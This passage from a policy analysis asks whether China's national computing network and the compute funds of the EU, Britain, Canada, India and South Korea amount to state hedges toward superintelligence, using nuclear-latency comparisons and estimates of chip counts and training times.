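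The details of the program mostly support the rival reading, that China wants to spread AI through its economy. Officials expect inference to take 85 percent of AI computing by 2030. Chongqing's plan sets targets of 10,000 companies using computing and 100 applications for AI Plus. Translators at Georgetown University describe MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* as industrial policy, with a good deal of attention to energy efficiency. Dong and colleagues (2026) evaluated East Data West Computing with company data from 2014 to 2023 and found that it led firms to make more use of their data and helped regional growth. The study mostly covers the years before the AI boom, but the outcomes it tests show what Chinese researchers think the program is supposed to achieve.

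This fits what Mazarr and Delaney report about Chinese experts, who tend to expect gradual progress and to doubt that today's models lead to superintelligence. But it is only partly reassuring. If China reaches the forecast of nearly 10,000 EFLOPS in 2030 and uses 85 percent of it for inference, about 1,500 EFLOPS would be left for training and everything else, which is more than half of all the AI computing it has today. And if AI systems ever do most AI research, they could run on the inference chips.

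Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race." Kreps and colleagues note that the contributors to their collection don't share a definition of it, and that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five races between the United States and China. China is clearly racing to put AI into its factories. Some of its companies are trying to match the best American models, and at least one has said it wants superintelligence. There is little evidence that the state is directing them toward superintelligence, and a spending total can't establish that it is.

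### The five conditions in China's case

China meets the condition of state strategy more clearly than the United States does, at least for the infrastructure. The planners chose the hubs, set the targets and now approve the big projects. But they chose to build a national computing network years before most governments had thought about superintelligence. Japan's plutonium program is a fair comparison because it also began for economic reasons. If the planners later gave the network a second purpose, it might appear in the December 2023 plan, but that plan's published aims are cheaper computing, safer technology and regional balance.

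China has the land, power and builders, and no foreign country can cut off its access to them, but it is weaker in chips. The National Data Administration itself admits to gaps in core technologies. A foreign chip embargo would do more harm in a dash of a few years than in one of a few months, as a blockade of Taiwan would for the United States. China could do a great deal alone, though probably more slowly than the United States, but it is hard to say more without knowing what share of the chips is Chinese and how good those are at training.

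The size of China's lag is uncertain. Trump puts the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half," while Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company could catch up in about six months if the United States paused. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the global frontier of model development. We can't infer from these assessments how long a Chinese dash would take, because both countries still lack some of the necessary research. China might meet the speed condition, especially if it stole an advanced model, but it hasn't demonstrated an option in Levite's sense.

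There is no good evidence of restraint in China's AI development. By the end of 2025, developers had filed 748 generative AI services with the authorities, but the filing requirement controls what companies offer the public. Beijing has not announced a cap on training runs or a ban on using AI to do AI research. Chinese developers train with fewer chips than their American rivals only because they have fewer.

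The published reasons for the network are economic, and its managers act consistently with them by penalizing idle capacity and subsidizing small customers. The network could still have a secret purpose. Because China is more closed than the United States, an analyst should allow more for the possibility of a hidden hedge there, but should not treat secrecy as proof of one.

The national network is worth watching because, if the interconnection plan works, officials may be able to see most of the country's AI chips by 2028 and send work to many of them. The same software could help a hospital in Chongqing rent a few processors or help free up 50 computing centers for a single job. Rules about which users and jobs get priority would show more about Beijing's intentions than the next total in EFLOPS.

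## National compute funds outside the United States and China

The United States and China could at least attempt a dash to superintelligence with the chips already on their soil. Other governments that fund AI computing have much less computing power to start with. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing performance at nearly 5 percent, compared with 14 percent for China and about 75 percent for the United States. Europe's real share may be smaller, because the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers and overrepresents government-owned ones.

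Most of these governments say they want to depend less on foreign computing. Two analysts go further and recommend that Europe copy the strategy of countries that could build nuclear weapons but haven't. They openly advocate a hedge, but its goal is a replacement for American AI rather than superintelligence.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU has 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. These supercomputing centers give free support to start-ups and small companies. The largest will have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, which the European Parliament (2025) describes as enough only for "middle-range" models.

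On July 30, 2026, the EU invited bids to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories." Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000. Private companies would build and run them. The public side would be an "anchor customer," buying computing time in advance so that investors take less risk, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). (EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.)

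The headline budget for the EU's planned AI gigafactories is €30 billion. The EU would pay up to €500 million for each medium site and €1 billion for each large one, for a total of €5 billion, and national governments would match that total. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that private investors are supposed to provide at least another €20 billion.

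Most of this money isn't secured. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, for a first phase, and the rest depends on a budget for 2028 onward that its members haven't agreed on. *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides for bidders, lists first-phase minimums of 25,000 H100-equivalent chips for a medium site and 40,000 for a large one. A medium gigafactory could therefore open with no more chips than the largest AI factory.

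Eighteen of the EU's 27 governments have together pledged about €3 billion for AI gigafactories, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. The Dutch government declined, writing in March that it had no room in its budget and didn't want to commit to a large advance reservation.

Companies showed interest in the EU's AI gigafactories but held back when they had to commit money. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that the EU had expected four or five expressions of interest and received 77. But by October no formal bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC moved the November 12 deadline to February 4, 2027, for medium sites and to December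 for large ones (December 3 according to ECO, December 30 according to El Derecho). Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said governments had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts.

Construction had still not begun in late November. EuroHPC expects the sites to start work within 18 months of selection. That looks optimistic, because Negele and colleagues put the average approval time for a new European data center at about 48 months.

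Some potential bidders also doubt that enough customers exist. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet's interviews with unnamed industry sources, reports that very few companies want to rent computing to train their own models. The tender apparently requires an equal split between training and inference, while the sources estimate that current demand is about 30 percent training and 70 percent inference. Training capacity beyond current demand would serve the EU's public goal of having companies develop large models in Europe.

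The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the rules on access. The EU can pay for up to 17 percent of a gigafactory's computing equipment, participating governments must at least match that, and each gets computing time in proportion to what it paid. The EU's share is free for public bodies, for EU-funded research and for innovation by small companies. EuroHPC's board can write special rules for projects that are "strategic for the Union" or related to security.

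Those last two categories are broad enough to cover almost anything, so an analyst looking for a hidden reserve would start there. But the same law also suggests a public use for the EU's computing hours that would fit poorly with preparing a dash toward superintelligence. EuroHPC can give the hours free to European teams building open frontier models. It would choose the teams by open competition, and they would have to make the results widely available to governments, scientists and businesses.

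### Britain, Canada, India and South Korea

Other governments have chosen different ways to pay for computing. Britain's compute roadmap of July 2025 promised up to £2 billion, more than half of it to expand a group of public research supercomputers twentyfold by 2030. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers and small companies apply for time on it.

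Canada announced its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, with up to C$2 billion in funding. It divided the money among private data centers, public supercomputers and a fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing. The maximum, roughly US$1.4 billion, is about 0.3 percent of what Stargate's backers said they would invest.

India mostly subsidizes chips it doesn't own. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore (US$1.25 billion) for computing, training courses and other programs. By late 2025, private cloud companies were offering about 38,000 chips at reduced prices through the mission to start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies.

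South Korea is the most ambitious of the four. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for government-backed computing and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Naver. The government wants Korean developers to build their own large models and has held a competition that gives the chosen teams computing power.

The table compares these programs with OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the campus's planned 1.2 gigawatts would run about 860,000 H100s. A large gigafactory would eventually have 100,000 chips, about 12 percent as many.

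| Program | Public money | Chips | Main users of the public share | Latest known status | Chips as a share of Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion for all 19 | Up to 25,000 at the largest | Start-ups, small firms, researchers | Rolling out in 2026 | 3% |
| One large EU gigafactory | €200 million from the EU, later up to €1 billion, plus matching funds | 40,000, later 100,000 | Public bodies, researchers, small firms | Bids due December 2026 | 5%, later 12% |
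| All seven EU gigafactories | €1 billion from the EU, later up to €5 billion, plus matching funds | 220,000, later 600,000 | As above | Construction not begun, November 2026 | 26%, later 70% |
| Britain | Up to £2 billion | 5,448 at Isambard-AI | Researchers, small firms | Running since 2025; expansion planned to 2030 | 0.6% |
| Canada | Up to C$2 billion | No single target | Researchers, companies | Funding announced December 2024 | – |
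| India | About ₹10,372 crore | About 38,000 | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | Available by late 2025 | 4% |
| South Korea | About ₩1.5 trillion in 2025 for the first chips | About 50,000 | Model developers, researchers | Supply deal announced October 2025 | 6% |

The figures for the last four countries date from 2024 and 2025, and their programs have probably grown since. The percentages are also rough. Most of the national shares are too high because Abilene's chips are newer than the H100 and do more work per watt. This applies less to South Korea, which has also ordered newer chips.

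A gigafactory that opens in late 2028 should also be compared with the data centers expected by then, not with Abilene. The first phase of all seven gigafactories together would have about 4 percent of the computing that Epoch AI projects for Stargate's New Mexico site by that date.

### A proposal for "AI latency"

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, accept that Europe can't compete with programs on this scale. They object to both strategies that Europeans usually discuss. One is to build a complete European supply of digital technology, which by one estimate would cost $300 billion and take a decade. The other, which they associate with the economist Luis Garicano, is to adopt foreign AI as fast as possible and profit from using it. They find this economically rational but argue that it would leave Europe with nothing to fall back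 on if it lost access.

Their alternative is "AI latency," in which Europe would use the best foreign models in normal times but keep the people, computing and institutions needed to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They take the idea from nuclear strategy and call Japan, with its civil nuclear industry and separated plutonium, the clearest example of nuclear latency.

They don't think all of Europe would agree to this, so they propose a coalition of willing countries. To join, a country would need an organization of its own that could build and adapt open models. In France this might be the AI company Mistral, in Germany the government's Sovereign Tech Agency, and in Britain an expanded version of an existing government AI team. The coalition would then need five things:

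1. A flagship program that practices adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It would also distill them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Ward-Jackson and McBride point to Singapore's SEA-LION program, which has built regional models from the American LLaMA and the Chinese Qwen.
2. Shared computing and high-quality datasets on the coalition's own soil, sufficient for serious training.
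3. People who know how to do every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing and deployment, and who already know one another.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practice switching from one model supplier to another.
5. An agreement on when to activate the plan.

The coalition would keep its flagship programs going in peacetime. As in wartime surge production, an agreed trigger would then start a rapid expansion or the training of a full general-purpose model. Possible triggers include sudden export restrictions or a cut in access to AI services that critical sectors depend on. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, because debating whether they were in a crisis would delay governments when they most needed to act quickly.

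They also insist that none of this capacity would sit idle, because the engineers who would adapt models for an emergency would build products for European companies day to day.

Despite the name, the proposal is a hedge, since the coalition would deliberately build an option and agree in advance when to use it. But Ward-Jackson and McBride say its purpose is to be able to "keep the lights on in a crisis," and they explicitly reject chasing the frontier, let alone superintelligence.

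Training a substitute looks feasible. Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training would take under five days on the 25,000 chips of a first-phase medium gigafactory, assuming the same speed and rate of use as in the earlier examples. If the public side used just the third of the time it had paid for, the run would take about two weeks. Isambard-AI could do it in three weeks. These times exclude experiments and failed attempts. R1 also came out in January 2025, so a model of that quality might not be good enough by the time of a crisis. A run ten times as large would still take only about four and a half months on the public third of one medium site.

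Running the model for everyone who had lost access would be harder. If European hospitals, banks and ministries all had to switch in the same week, they would need far more inference than a training center could spare. Distilling the model into smaller ones would help, because they need less compute to run.

The trigger is the weakest part of the plan. An armed attack is usually obvious, but a supplier could act in less obvious ways, such as raising prices, delaying its best models for European customers by six months, or restricting a few sensitive uses. Ward-Jackson and McBride include "regulatory divergence" among the possible triggers, and governments could reasonably argue about that for years. The gigafactory delays suggest that European governments would not find it easy to act together quickly.

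### How far the nuclear comparison goes

A European government that adopted the plan would resemble Narang's insurance hedger, a state that keeps the option to build nuclear weapons in case its protector abandons it. The United States protects Japan with nuclear weapons and supplies much of Europe's AI. In both cases, the fallback would be a domestic replacement for what the United States had provided.

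A small nuclear arsenal may deter a country with thousands of warheads, because even a crude weapon can destroy a city. But an AI model a year behind the frontier might handle a ministry's paperwork well and still be nearly useless against a rival's superintelligence. Europe could therefore protect its public services with such a model and have no protection against the outcome that worries Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

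The fallback is also allowed and common, whereas Japan would break a treaty if it built a bomb without first withdrawing. European companies already train and sell AI models, so their governments can't be said to be holding back from building them. Negele and colleagues placed these models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025. For many everyday tasks, Europe may already have its good-enough model, as long as the company that makes it survives and stays European.

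In a dispute with the United States, Europe's fallback would be computing capacity that depends on American chip companies. Japan's nuclear program had a milder version of this problem because it relied on imported uranium, but Japan built up enough separated plutonium for many bombs, and plutonium doesn't go out of date as chips do.

Even the deterrence that Ward-Jackson and McBride hope for works differently from that of a nuclear hedger, which can threaten to arm. Having a spare AI model mainly makes a supplier's threat less frightening, which is useful but wouldn't alarm anyone enough to provoke sabotage.

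### Who controls an imported chip?

European officials say control is the point of the program. Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that European industry needs computing "without the possibility of third country interference." Under the requirements in EuroHPC's slides, each site would have to be immune from foreign legal interference, keep its data under EU law, and be coordinated by a European-controlled company.

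The European sites would still depend on foreign chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to ensure that bidders can get processors. *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay based on an expert roundtable in Amsterdam in March 2026, warns that the sites risk relying entirely on hardware suppliers that are almost all large non-European companies.

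Foreign chips that a compute fund has already installed in Spain would keep running under an American export ban. The ban could stop replacements, spare parts and perhaps software support, so the site would slowly fall behind. An imported stock is therefore adequate for a single emergency training run and a few years of basic service. A state hedging toward superintelligence would have to keep buying chips, and its supplier could refuse the next order. Compute funds that depend on imports thus partly meet the domestic capacity condition for a substitute model, but fail it for superintelligence.

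The owner may not control all the computing time either. In the EU's model, the public side would get at most about a third of a gigafactory's computing time. According to the slides, "anchor customers," including international cloud companies, could also keep operational control of the capacity they use. An American company might therefore be running the largest block of chips in a European sovereign gigafactory during a dispute with Washington.

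Officials and national representatives would sit on a public governance body for each site, which could veto sensitive foreign access, changes of ownership, moving critical equipment out of the EU, and changes to the site's strategic purpose. Those powers could keep a gigafactory under European control, but they wouldn't let the body order operators to set aside their customers' work for a national project. The law otherwise protects the operators' autonomy. India has a similar problem, because private companies own the chips it subsidizes. Britain has the clearest public control over a machine, but that machine is one of the smallest in the table.

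Europe could retaliate by withholding the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Negele and colleagues doubt that this gives Europe much influence, because its own dependencies, its divided governments and the risk of American retaliation would make the threat hard to use. So far Washington has been more successful at directing ASML's exports than Europe has been at using them as leverage, since American pressure led the Dutch to block sales of these machines to China. Withholding the machines would also mainly reduce the supply of chips in later years, while a European company that lost its AI service would be affected the same day.

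European chips could eventually help. The European Commission hopes that steady demand from gigafactories will encourage chip design in Europe, and according to the slides, bidders are asked to consider European hardware where it is competitive, especially in the second phase. But chips designed in Europe would probably still have to be made abroad, most likely in Taiwan.

### Are the funds too small to matter?

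At full size, a large gigafactory would take 145 days to complete the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP if it did nothing else. If the run could use only the public third of the gigafactory's time, it would take about 14 months. Private developers in Europe aren't waiting for the public funds, and Mistral announced its own $1.2 billion data center investment in Sweden in February.

If all seven full-size gigafactories worked as one machine, they could finish the example run in 24 days. The law requires any gigafactory spread over several sites to operate as "an integrated technical entity" with very fast connections, which is one of the features a hedging government would want. But the rule applies only within each gigafactory, and EuroHPC expects to put the seven in at least seven countries. Spreading them out suits governments that each want a site in return for their money more than it would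 suit a planner who wanted one enormous training run.

Europe could also pool its compute with Britain, Canada, South Korea and Japan. In the slides, the tender is already open to companies from all the rich democracies in the OECD. An alliance like this might have enough chips to matter, but it would still depend on the few American companies that supplied most of them, unless a member learned to make its own. South Korea could at least add some bargaining power, because it leads in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

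Small programs benefit more than large ones when training a model of a given capability takes less compute. Abilene would have about 8.6 times as many H100 equivalents as a full-size large gigafactory. The gigafactory could match what Abilene can train today after about two years at the slow end of Barnett's range for how quickly the required compute falls, or about six months at the fast end.

The model a country needs to run a tax office gets cheaper every year, which helps a great deal if the country wants a substitute for foreign models. It helps much less in a race to superintelligence, because the leaders benefit from the same better methods and still have more chips. A small program could succeed in that race only if it found a method the others lacked, or if reaching superintelligence second turned out to be good enough.

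### The funds and the other conditions

The funds meet the condition of state strategy, at least for access to computing. Governments chose these programs, wrote laws for them and budgeted money for them. The funds don't meet the speed condition for superintelligence. No program in the table has enough chips to match the American leaders, and Europe employs few of the researchers who might make up for the shortage. Negele and colleagues cite 2022 figures in which continental Europe had about 8 percent of the top AI talent.

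None of these governments appears to be exercising restraint either. Their developers train the best models they can afford, and Europe's training runs are modest because of limited budgets. None of the governments has announced a point at which developers should stop.

Some European leaders take very advanced AI seriously, which matters for the purpose condition. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a 2025 conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." In its April 2025 action plan, which launched the gigafactories, the Commission expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks." The Council's January 2026 law contains almost the same sentence, but with "AI" in place of "Artificial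 General Intelligence (AGI)."

The edit conceals little, since the original plan is still public, and the lawyers may simply have avoided a term with no agreed definition. Negele and colleagues looked for a serious European approach to artificial general intelligence. They found that officials had limited awareness of frontier progress and that existing strategies weren't integrated enough to deal with it. They recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare.

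The EU's bargaining also fits insurance much better than a hedge toward superintelligence. El Derecho reports that the EU presented its letters of intent with the American chipmakers as part of its recent trade agreement with the United States. That makes sense if the EU wants a dependable supply of chips. If it wanted compute that nobody abroad could cut off, it would be uneasy about relying on the United States, and it would probably have initially committed more than €1 billion.
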